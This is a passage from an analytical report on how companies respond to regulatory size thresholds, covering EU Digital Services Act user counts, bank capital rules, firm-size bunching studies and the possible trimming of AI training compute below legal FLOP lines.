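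If the revised figure is right, Technius's count was about 15% too low, the Commission's was about 66% too high, and Stripchat should never have been on the list. The Commission removed it in May 2025, after a year below the threshold, but the extra duties continued until that September, having applied for about 17 months. The court found that the company had used an unreliable method, which does not show that it tried to deceive anyone.

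Pornhub has a similar dispute with the Commission. The site said it had 33 million monthly users in the six months to July 2023, according to tv3.lt's *Europos Sąjunga sugriežtino taisykles trims stambioms pornografijos svetainėms*. The Commission considered the figure unreliable and used Similarweb's data instead. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU's DSA* reports that Pornhub wants Similarweb's numbers audited as strictly as its own. Similarweb's 40% cut to Stripchat's figure makes that request more reasonable, though it doesn't show that its figure for Pornhub was also wrong.

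heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports that Pornhub, Stripchat, XVideos and XNXX all later published much lower user numbers, and that by their own counts only XNXX was still above the threshold. Pornhub and XVideos were nevertheless still on the Commission's list in November 2026. Nobody has established whether the sites lost users or changed how they counted them.

### Zalando: who has seen another seller's goods

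Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside goods from other companies. Only the part with outside sellers is an online platform under the DSA, so only people exposed to those sellers' information count toward the threshold. Zalando claimed about 30 million such users, based on the outside sellers' share of sales by value. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people.

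The General Court ruled for the Commission against Zalando in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando and outside sellers offered some of the same products on shared pages, where shoppers learned who the seller was only after, for example, choosing a size. Zalando couldn't tell which shoppers had seen outside sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed to it.

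Sales are a poor measure of exposure because people look at many things they don't buy. Zalando's figures imply that outside sellers made about 36% of sales. Suppose 36% of the products people viewed also came from outside sellers, and each shopper viewed two products at random. About 59% of shoppers, or 49 million people, would then have seen at least one product from an outside seller, which is above the threshold. Real shoppers don't choose at random, so this is only a rough illustration.

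This was an honest dispute over a definition. Zalando was open about its method, and the Commission's list now shows both of the company's figures, 74.5 million for its own retail business and 26.8 million for outside sellers. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and that the lack of a common method led to uneven application of the law. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep better records, but also to redesign their sites so that fewer people see the part that counts toward the threshold.

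### Telegram: a figure just below the threshold

The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, and the Commission said it was in touch with the company, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). If Telegram had missed one user in eleven, the true figure would have been just above 45 million. PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count* reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre was making its own estimate of the user count that August.

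After the figure of 41 million, Telegram published no further number and said only that it was below the threshold, according to Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón. In its February 2025 update, Telegram reported that its public channels had "significantly fewer than 45 million" monthly users and gave a more detailed breakdown to support this. A Commission spokesman said the company had addressed one of the points in question by counting only its open channels, according to the Irish Examiner's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million*.

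Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón doubt that Telegram's EU user count includes everyone its channels reach, because anyone can read a public channel without subscribing. They also find it odd that the EU count has stayed below the threshold while the worldwide total has passed a billion. Worldwide growth is weak evidence about the EU, because it does not show where the new users live. A member of the European Parliament has cited independent research that puts the EU figure above 45 million.

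The Commission was still examining Telegram's numbers in August 2026, when Austria asked it to consider closed groups too, according to Anadolu's *Austria seeks stricter EU oversight of Telegram* (2026). Telegram was not on the list in November. After more than two years of questions, nobody has published a finding that Telegram misreported its user numbers or independently confirmed that they were accurate.

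Some companies have reported figures just above the threshold. Roblox, a games platform, declared 46.6 million users, and WhatsApp initially declared 46.8 million for its public channels. Either could have avoided the extra duties by finding grounds to deduct about 4% of its users. A count of services just below the threshold would show whether others did this, but a statement such as Telegram's can't be used in that count.

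### Services that count only in part

Several designated services combine functions that count towards the DSA's threshold with others that don't. The table shows how companies and officials have divided four of these services.

| Service | Counted towards the threshold | Left out | Monthly EU users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Public channels | Private messages | 51.7 million | Designated in January 2026 |
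| Telegram | Public channels | Private messages and closed groups | "Significantly fewer than 45 million" | Not designated |
| Zalando | Outside sellers' goods | Zalando's own goods | 26.8 million by its own count | Designated on a total of 83 million |
| ChatGPT | Web search | Chat without web search | 159.1 million | Designated in August 2026 |

The law itself requires this division for WhatsApp. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) calls it a "hybrid service" and applies the threshold only to channels, which broadcast to a wide audience. A company would be gaming the threshold only if it moved broadcast content into a feature that doesn't count, such as very large closed groups.

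OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, nearly three times the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the open question was legal: whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. The Commission did not decide that it is until 31 August 2026. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI undercounted its users.

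Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, since many conversations involve no web search. They say it is unsettled whether the extra duties cover the chat function, but argue that chat could be one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

ChatGPT is far enough above the threshold that this division doesn't affect its designation, but the developer of a smaller chatbot could use it to stay below the line. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million monthly users and searches the web at least once for 80% of them, giving it 48 million search users. If the developer makes it search less often and the share falls to 70%, the count drops to 42 million. The developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it made the change to save money on searches.

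A similar case arose under the Digital Markets Act, a related EU law that designates dominant services partly by their number of business users. In July 2023 Meta limited how many advertisements each person could post on Facebook Marketplace. According to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*, this removed the criterion for identifying business users. The Commission designated Marketplace anyway, using data from the previous three years, but took it off the list in April 2025. Euronews (2026) reports that the General Court annulled the original designation in June 2026, partly because the Commission had ignored the change. As with Nvidia's slower chips, the change altered the product and took it below a threshold, but neither account reports a finding on why Meta made it.

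### Counting the users of an AI model

The Joint Research Centre has published a proposal to use an AI model's reach, meaning the number of people who directly interact with it, as a sign of systemic risk under the AI Act (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*). A biased model with millions of users could do widespread harm even if it were far from the technical frontier, and a compute threshold would miss it.

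CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal for providers to send monthly user figures to the Commission's AI Office. The figures would cover people who use the model through an app or website and those who use it through an API, which lets another company's software use the model. Very small providers would not have to report. The AI Act already lists reach among the grounds for designating a model, so the proposal would mainly give the Commission regular data for using a power it already has.

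Companies lose revenue when they turn users away, so reducing their real reach is less attractive than choosing a favourable counting method, which costs almost nothing. The proposal would leave the choice of method to providers unless the Commission fixed it.

Duplicate users would be harder to remove than under the DSA, because a provider often can't see who uses its customers' apps. Suppose 30 million people use a provider's own chatbot, and two other companies' apps built on the same model have 20 million and 15 million users. If nobody uses more than one of the three, the model reaches 65 million people. If everyone who uses the other apps also uses the chatbot, it reaches 30 million. With a threshold of 45 million, whether the provider was covered would depend on its assumption about overlap. If anyone can download a model, its provider may have no user data.

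The proposal would also have Zalando's problem when an app uses several models and its records don't show which one answered each user. A provider could even split its users deliberately, sending half of 60 million to one model and half to another so that each reached only 30 million. Counting users across all of a provider's models would prevent this, but it would also cover a company with many small models that each have few users.

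Bounced visits should cause less trouble, since a person who types a question has clearly interacted with the model. It would be harder to tell whether someone has used an AI summary that appears unrequested above search results. Where audiences overlap, the Commission could follow the Zalando ruling and count every user as a separate person unless the provider shows otherwise. That would overstate reach at first, but it would give providers a reason to collect the missing data.

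## Bank capital: a simple ratio beside a complex formula

Large banks, like the platforms that count their own users, supply many of the numbers that determine their legal duties. They must also meet a simple rule and a complex one at the same time, so banking allows a more direct comparison of the two than any AI law does. Both rules set a minimum amount of capital, which is shareholder funding that the bank never has to repay. When loans go bad, shareholders bear the losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Banks tend to choose too little capital because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue make borrowing cheap.

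### Two ways to set the minimum

Under the complex rule, a bank multiplies each loan or investment by a percentage that rises with its risk, and its capital must be at least 8% of the sum, known as risk-weighted assets. The simple rule, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets without regard to risk, and the international minimum is 3%. Both minimums come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own law.

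Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets: €20 billion in government bonds, €40 billion in mortgages and €40 billion in unsecured loans to companies. With risk weights of 0%, 50% and 100%, its risk-weighted assets are €60 billion, so it needs €4.8 billion of capital. Under the leverage ratio it needs €3 billion. If it has €5 billion, it meets both minimums, with a risk-weighted ratio of 8.3% and a leverage ratio of 5%.

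Fixed weights like these come from the first Basel agreement, of 1988. It gave every company loan the same weight, so a bank could lend to a riskier company at a higher interest rate without needing more capital. The second agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to correct this by letting banks estimate each borrower's risk with their own models, once supervisors had approved them. *The dog and the frisbee*, by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), puts the first agreement at 30 pages, the second at 347 and the third, from 2010, at 616. The number of calculations a large bank needed rose from fewer than ten to several million. The third agreement also introduced the international leverage ratio.

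### Models that understated risk

The most important estimate in these models is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within the next year. A lower estimate means a lower risk weight, so the bank needs less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines whether German banks' estimates were too low, using central-bank records of company loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks had adopted the models, but those 45 accounted for about half of the loans.

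Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so two banks could lend to the same company under different rules. One bank's estimate determined how much capital its loan required, while the other bank's estimate did not affect capital because its loan still had a fixed weight. Both banks were predicting the same event, yet estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. For a loan with the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital from 5.2% of the loan to between 5.9% and 6.1%.

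Behn and colleagues also compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults. On average, banks predicted that 1.8% of the loans under the new rules would default within a year, and 2.6% did. For loans that still had fixed weights, the same banks predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The underestimates persisted through the recovery, so the recession at the start of the period can't explain them.

The underestimates were worst for the loans with the lowest estimated default rates, where they saved the most capital because the formula that converts a probability into a risk weight is steepest there. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, and the actual rate was 0.53%. If banks had used actual default rates for all the loans, the capital required for the unsecured part under the new rules would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%, with €24.4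 billion of the increase coming from that quarter. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

Intent is harder to establish. Interest rates averaged 8.8% on the loans under the new rules and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that banks knew which loans were riskier. But Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only about 12,000 of some 297,000 yearly loan records. Some of the error may be unintentional. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model estimates the lowest risk may offer the best terms and win the loan.

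Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. The worst underestimates were on new loans. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules, and supervisors would easily have noticed if they had. Supervisors checked one model at a time and didn't see the interest rates, so they had little chance of finding the pattern.

US data show a similar pattern. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 large banks gave supervisors for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same loan, by up to one percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that this could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%, though their slides on the study put the maximum reduction at 20%. The bias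 was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less.

Errors show up sooner in trading, where a bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used these estimates from 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, its losses exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times in the following quarter, compared with a quarterly average of 0.54 times.

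The trading rules also set a threshold. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate five times in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Banks just over the threshold exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank under the threshold has a strong reason to estimate cautiously so that it stays there, while a bank over it already faces much of the penalty.

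### Whether a simple measure predicts failure better

Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators were wrong to pursue complexity at all. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. They thought regulators who understand the financial system poorly would also do better with a simple rule.

One study examined about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them collapsed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of the failed banks and the survivors did not differ significantly. The failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant gap.

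Among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed, the result reversed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work well for banks with simple businesses. They also point out that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. If that explains the reversal, leverage may have predicted failure among the large banks partly because many of them had never faced such a minimum.

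They also tested how well failures can be predicted from scarce data, by fitting a model with five kinds of indicator to 100 of the US banks and using it to predict failures among others. The model did worse than each indicator alone, and worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and other liquid assets a bank held. This is good evidence for using few indicators when data are scarce, but it does not support the leverage ratio, because the test measured capital only by the risk-weighted ratio.

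In a blog post two weeks after the speech, Kwak (2012) described the debate over financial rules as mostly a "shouting match over broad principles" between supporters of simple rules and supporters of complex ones.

Haldane and Madouros raised the main objection to their own argument, which is that a leverage ratio gives banks a reason to take more risk with each euro of assets, making the ratio a worse guide to which banks will fail. They therefore proposed giving the two ratios more equal weight. They also considered a 3% minimum leverage ratio too low. A minimum of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and protecting the largest banks against failure would have taken more than 7%.

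Behn and colleagues also favour simpler rules, but they leave open whether the models' benefits outweighed the missing capital. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, and credit may have gone to better uses.

### How banks got around the simple ratio

A bank can improve its leverage ratio by shrinking its total assets just before it measures them. According to the Basel Committee's *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* (2018), banks must meet the 3% minimum at all times, but the international standard required them to calculate the published ratio only at the end of each quarter. Regulators call the resulting quarter-end dip in assets window dressing.

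Much of it takes place in the repo market. In a repo, a bank borrows cash for a short time against securities, and it can lend that cash to someone else against other securities. The lending is safe, so it needs little capital under the risk-weighted rule, but it adds to total assets. Suppose the invented bank, with its €5 billion of capital, adds €25 billion of this lending. Its assets rise to €125 billion and its leverage ratio falls to 4%. If it winds the lending down for the last three days of a 90-day quarter, it can report assets of €100 billion and a ratio of 5%. With daily averaging, it would report assets of about €124 billion and a ratio of 4.0%.

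An analysis published by Finadium found that the quarter-end drop in major euro-area banks' repo borrowing grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion after they began disclosing the ratio in early 2015. The pattern was especially strong in places that used quarter-end figures, so the reporting date is the likely cause. The US and some other countries required daily averages, according to the consultancy FedFin.

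In 2018 the Basel Committee called window dressing unacceptable, but the practice evidently continued. In June 2019 the committee told banks to publish daily averages for repos and similar trades alongside their quarter-end figures, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee overhauls leverage ratio to tackle ‘window dressing’*. This changed what banks disclose but not how the minimum is calculated. The committee said it would keep considering whether to amend the calculation, according to a summary by Japan's Financial Services Agency (2019). The US had tried a different remedy in 1869, when it began asking banks for reports on surprise dates, as Haldane and Madouros recount.

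Banks can also respond to a leverage ratio by buying riskier assets. If the invented bank sells its €20 billion of government bonds and lends the money to companies, the leverage ratio still requires €3 billion of capital. With fixed risk weights, the requirement would rise from €4.8 billion to €6.4 billion. Haldane and Madouros don't estimate how much banks have shifted to riskier assets in this way. Their result for small US banks is consistent with such a shift, but only as indirect evidence.

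### Why regulators kept both rules

A bank has to meet both minimums, so

required capital = the larger of 8% of risk-weighted assets and 3% of total assets

A bank can't lower its leverage requirement by understating risk, and if it buys riskier assets, its risk-weighted requirement rises unless its models underestimate the added risk. A bank that wants to operate with very little capital therefore has to get around both rules. This is the usual argument for keeping the leverage ratio as a backstop, a simple minimum that still applies when the complex formula sets the requirement too low.

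The table applies the two rules to the invented bank, before and after it exchanges its bonds for company loans. The company loans are assumed to resemble the quarter of German loans with the lowest risk estimates. Banks needed capital of 1.9% for those loans by their own estimates, but 6.1% by actual default rates. The mortgages keep their fixed weight. The last row shows a floor at 80% of the fixed-weight requirement, which regulators used temporarily when they introduced the second Basel agreement.

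| Basis of the requirement | Original assets | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk weights | €4.8 billion | €6.4 billion |
| Bank's own estimates | €2.4 billion | €2.7 billion |
| Actual default rates | €4.0 billion | €5.3 billion |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | €3.0 billion | €3.0 billion |
| Floor at 80% of fixed weights | €3.8 billion | €5.1 billion |

With the original assets, the bank's own estimates leave it with about €1.7 billion less capital than actual defaults would justify, and the leverage ratio restores a little over a third of that. After the exchange, the shortfall is €2.5 billion and the leverage ratio restores only a tenth. The floor comes close to the right figure in both cases because it combines risk weights with numbers that the bank can't influence.

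A backstop also has to be high enough to constrain banks. The 3% leverage ratio requires more capital than the 8% rule only when a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%. The German loans under the new rules had an average weight of 49%, so a bank with only such loans could have understated their risk without the leverage ratio becoming the stricter requirement. At 4%, the minimum that Haldane and Madouros found best, the leverage ratio would have been stricter at any average weight below 50%.

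Regulators have since limited banks' own models without abolishing them. Behn and colleagues describe a 2017 package that set floors for estimated default probabilities and limited how far a bank's models could reduce its capital requirement below the standard one. When they wrote in 2021, major countries had not yet put it into effect. Haldane and Madouros had warned that floors alone would leave the underlying complexity, and wanted to remove banks' own models from the rules.

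### No formula to simplify in AI

The German evidence is most relevant to AI developers' risk assessments of their own models. A provider that contests its status under the EU AI Act supplies most of the evidence itself, much as a bank supplies its own default estimates. The German banks' estimates were too low even though supervisors had approved the models behind them. If an AI law gave developers lighter duties for estimating lower risk, their estimates would probably drift downwards too.

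Risk estimates that are too low would also be harder to catch in AI than in banking. Thousands of companies default on loans every year, so Behn and colleagues could compare predicted defaults with actual ones. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so an estimate ten times too low could go unnoticed for years.

The banking evidence can't show whether training compute is a good simple measure of AI risk. Regulators had an accepted formula for bank risk, and Haldane and Madouros could test it and the leverage ratio against 37 bank failures. AI has no accepted risk formula to simplify and too few disasters for such a test. Haldane and Madouros's results with small samples are still a reason not to build an elaborate index of AI risk on so little data.

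The capital rule for loans also has no sudden jump like the one at a compute threshold, because a slightly riskier loan requires only slightly more capital. A bank can therefore save some capital by understating the risk of any loan, but a developer benefits from understating compute only if that brings the reported total below the threshold.

Training compute is less open to window dressing, because a developer can't undo past operations before the reporting date. Measures taken at a single moment, such as the speed of a computing cluster or the number of chips a customer is renting, have the same weakness as a quarter-end balance sheet. Regulators who use them could ask for daily averages or check on surprise dates.

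## Company-size cutoffs: how gaming shows up in data

The bank studies identified risk estimates that were too low by comparing them with later defaults and losses. No later event reveals a company's true headcount or a model's true training compute, so researchers compare the number of companies just below a cutoff with the number just above it. They use a method called bunching estimation to measure the excess below the cutoff and infer how much companies would pay to avoid the rule.

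### How the method works

Suppose a country gives firms new duties once they have 50 employees. A researcher counts the firms of each size, then estimates how many there would have been without the rule, either by fitting a smooth curve to sizes well away from 50 or by using counts from years before the rule. The researcher then subtracts the estimates from the actual counts, as in this invented example.

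| Employees | Expected without the rule | Counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 0 |
| 47 | 1,130 | 1,180 | +50 |
| 48 | 1,090 | 1,240 | +150 |
| 49 | 1,040 | 1,840 | +800 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 450 | −550 |
| 51 | 960 | 660 | −300 |
| 52 | 920 | 820 | −100 |
| 53 | 890 | 840 | −50 |
| 54 | 860 | 860 | 0 |

There are 1,000 extra firms below the cutoff and 1,000 missing above it, which is consistent with firms moving from one side to the other. The width of the gap also gives an estimate of the cost of the duties. Some firms that would have had 53 employees shrink to 49, but firms that would have had 54 don't. If cutting four workers costs a 53-employee firm €8,000 a year in profit, the duties must cost it about the same. For this firm, D equals the cost of escaping in the inequality from the first section.

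A count of firms by size doesn't show how a firm came to report 49 workers. It may have stopped hiring, which is doing less; moved three people to a sister company, which is avoidance; or left three of its 52 workers off the form, which is evasion.

### French firms at 50 employees

A French firm with 50 employees must set up an elected works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect of these duties in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using tax records on about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates use manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000.

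Away from the 50-employee cutoff, the number of firms follows a power law, meaning that doubling the size always reduces the number by the same proportion. With the estimated exponent of about 1.8, firms with 80 employees should be 29% as common as firms with 40. Near the cutoff, there are more firms than the curve predicts starting at about 46 employees, with the largest excess at 49, and then fewer than it predicts until about 59. Beyond that, the curve has the same slope as before but at a lower level.

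A one-off cost of crossing the line would explain only the excess of firms just below it and the shortage just above it. Garicano and colleagues therefore attribute the lower number of larger firms to a cost that rises with each worker, which they estimate at 2.3% of wages. They also estimate a negative fixed cost, perhaps because the required record-keeping helps firms run better. For a firm with 50 employees, the net cost is about 21% of one average worker's pay, or about €6,700 a year. They estimate the national loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

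The cost estimates depend heavily on the model, so bunching is much better evidence that firms respond to a rule than of how much the rule costs. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* fits a different model to the same break and finds a one-time cost of about a year's average salary, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%.

Garicano and colleagues also checked whether business groups were splitting themselves into small subsidiaries. The break appears among stand-alone firms too, so splitting can't explain all of it. But the break is smaller when they combine the subsidiaries in each group, which suggests that some groups do split.

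### Shrinking or misreporting

Garicano and colleagues doubted that firms were lying about their size, because workers are hard to hide and France had 2,190 inspectors checking compliance in 2009. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu tested this in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022). They compared the headcount each employer declared on its tax return with a count of the same workforce rebuilt from social security records, which list every job with its start and end dates. The spike at 49 workers appears only in the declared figures.

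About half of firms declare too few workers even at sizes where they gain nothing by it, so a discrepancy alone is weak evidence of gaming. But at the cutoff, the share rises to about 70%. Firms that leave out exactly one worker become more common at a true size of 50, and firms that leave out two become more common at 51. The pattern continues past 20 missing workers. Random errors wouldn't produce this pattern, and firms that overstate their size don't show a matching one.

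Misreporting also seems to help firms avoid the duty to have a works council. The share of firms with a council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reaches 50, but there is no jump when the true size does. The law bases the duty on full-time equivalents, not on the headcount in the tax return, but workers and unions can't see the contracts they would need to calculate the legal figure. *Do firms under-report their workforce at 49 employees?* (2022), from the French policy institute IPP, concludes that compliance depends in practice on the declared number.

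The inspectors were looking for workers who weren't registered with social security, and these firms had registered theirs. The headcount on the tax return usually doesn't affect the tax due, so nobody checks it and there is no substantial penalty for a false figure. The duties can cost a typical firm tens of thousands of euros.

Garicano and colleagues report similar results when they use social security data, because their estimate depends mostly on the lower number of firms with more than 50 workers, not on the spike. They also found that hours and investment per worker rise just below the cutoff, as they would if firms were making do with fewer people. But if those averages are calculated from declared headcount, misreporting would produce the same rise. A firm with 51 workers that declares 49 would appear to get 4% more hours from each. Askenazy and colleagues make a convincing case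 that much of the spike is false reporting, but it is less clear whether the rules also hold back larger firms.

### US listed companies and their exemptions

American listed companies have less room to misstate their size, at least when a rule measures it by public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) examines three cutoffs using floats collected from companies' annual reports for 1994 to 2018. For each exemption, the table shows the float that the largest bunching company would have had without the rule and the yearly cost that company avoided.

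| Cutoff | What companies below it escape | Largest company that bunches | Yearly cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | An outside audit of internal controls, and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Several disclosure and audit rules, for recently listed companies | $838 million | $713,000 |

Share prices move, so a company can't stop exactly at $75 million. Ewens and colleagues therefore don't look for a spike. They compare the share of companies below each value with the share in years without the rule. Bunching raises the first share above the second, and the area between the two curves is roughly a triangle, so

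width of the response = √(2 × area ÷ density)

where density is the share of companies expected in each million dollars of float near the cutoff. If the density is 1% and the area is 2, the width is √(2 × 2 ÷ 0.01) = 20. Companies with up to $20 million too much float are then getting under the line.

The excess appeared only in years when each rule applied, and not at three placebo cutoffs with no legal effect. Companies near a real cutoff took on more debt and paid more to shareholders, which reduced their float. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter used to measure float. Their investment, total assets and profitability did not change noticeably, which makes this a fairly pure case of avoidance.

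All three cutoffs exist to spare smaller companies, but each gave companies just above it a reason to get below it. In 2008 the regulator extended the lighter disclosure rules to companies with a float of up to $75 million, and the bunching at $25 million is absent in the years after that. The range of companies affected was fairly narrow, varying from 8% above the lowest cutoff to 27% above the middle one. An exemption can therefore be worth having despite the bunching if it helps many small companies and tempts only a few larger ones to get below the cutoff.

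The exemption at $700 million also has a revenue limit of about $1 billion. Ewens and colleagues studied the float because revenue is much harder for companies to manipulate. That difficulty is a point in favour of the $500 million revenue line in the state AI laws.

More cutoffs don't always produce more visible bunching. Garicano and colleagues note that Portugal has many size thresholds but no clear spike at any of them. Each threshold may add too little burden to be worth avoiding, or firms' responses may be too scattered to see. France has another cutoff at 10 employees, but its estimated cost per worker is close to zero in most industries. Several French subsidies for small firms also end at about 50 employees, so a firm that declares 49 may be protecting a subsidy rather than avoiding a works council.

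### The same test on AI models

Nobody appears to have published a bunching test for AI models near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A test would have to rely on outsiders' estimates of compute and an incomplete list of models. Epoch AI warns that the true number of models well below the frontier, for example at 10^23 FLOP, could easily be four times higher than its projections.

There are also too few models. Pistillo and Villalobos put the number above 10^25 at around 20 in early 2025, spread over the whole range. Suppose a researcher expected ten models in the band just below the line and ten in the band just above it, but three developers trimmed their runs to get under it. The count would be 13 below and seven above. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction about 13% of the time. With 1,000 firms in each band, as in the French example, the same rate of trimming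 would give 1,300 and 700, a split that chance would almost never produce.

Measurement error would make even a strong response harder to detect. If outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations might appear to have used between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25. Garicano and colleagues simulated this problem for French firms and found that the bulge and the gap became almost impossible to see when the typical error was raised to a factor of about 1.6. Two standard ways of estimating a model's compute already differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average (see the section on the EU count).

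The smooth curve is also harder to draw. The largest training runs grow every year, so counts from before a law are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Developers also train families of models in a few sizes on the same data, which creates clusters unrelated to any law. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the 15.6 trillion tokens in the first section's example would take 6.6 × 10^24 operations, somewhat below the EU line, but only because 70 billion was the next size down.

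### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Developers also have commercial reasons to use less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the fall without mentioning regulation.

Until recently, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million and $2 million. In Epoch AI's comparison of two models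 on difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48%, while o1, a version trained to reason and given more time to do so, scored 77% with a small amount of extra compute.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and computing power for experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

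These are outsiders' inferences, and OpenAI has not published the compute figures. But the legal explanation is weak, because President Trump had revoked the federal reporting order seven months before GPT-5 came out and California's law was not yet in force. Epoch AI also cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, which suggests the company was not cutting back overall.

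According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) puts GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 operations, so those models would fall below about 6.6 × 10^25, under the federal order's 10^26 line. The order applied for more than a year of that period, but it required only an inexpensive report, and Epoch AI's commercial explanation accounts for the cluster without it. A researcher who looked only at the counts could easily have seen gaming. Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

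### Data that would make the test possible

The French misreporting study suggests that a regulator should collect two separate figures for each model, the developer's reported total and an estimate from chip-hours and utilisation logs. The two would differ for many innocent reasons, such as failed experiments that the developer may leave out, but these differences should be about as large for a model at 5 × 10^24 as for one at 1.1 × 10^25. If the reported total fell below the estimate mainly when the estimate was just over the threshold, and by just enough to bring the model under it, that would be strong evidence of misreporting.

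The regulator would need these figures for models on both sides of the threshold, so developers would have to start reporting at perhaps a third of it. Training plans filed before each run would help the regulator tell cuts made to stay under the threshold from ordinary changes of plan. The regulator would also need to know which companies belong to the same group, since French groups look different once their subsidiaries are added together.

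Changing the threshold would provide the best test. If the European Commission raised its line from 10^25 to 10^26, any excess just below 10^25 that came from gaming should fade, as the one at $25 million of float did, and a new excess should form just below 10^26. Commercial explanations such as Epoch AI's don't predict that the cluster would move with the law. For this test, the Commission would have to start collecting the figures before it moved the line.

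The small number of models will continue to make trimming hard to detect for some years. If 30 models were expected on each side of the threshold, the hypothetical trimming rate would put 39 below and 21 above, a split that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The median forecasts cited earlier imply roughly 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2028. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about 12 would be within 40% of the lower threshold.

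Even with good data, a bunching test would detect only developers that land close to the threshold. It would miss a developer that distils a large unreleased model into a product trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, which is far below the EU threshold.

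## The $10,000 cash report: a simple line with an offence for splitting

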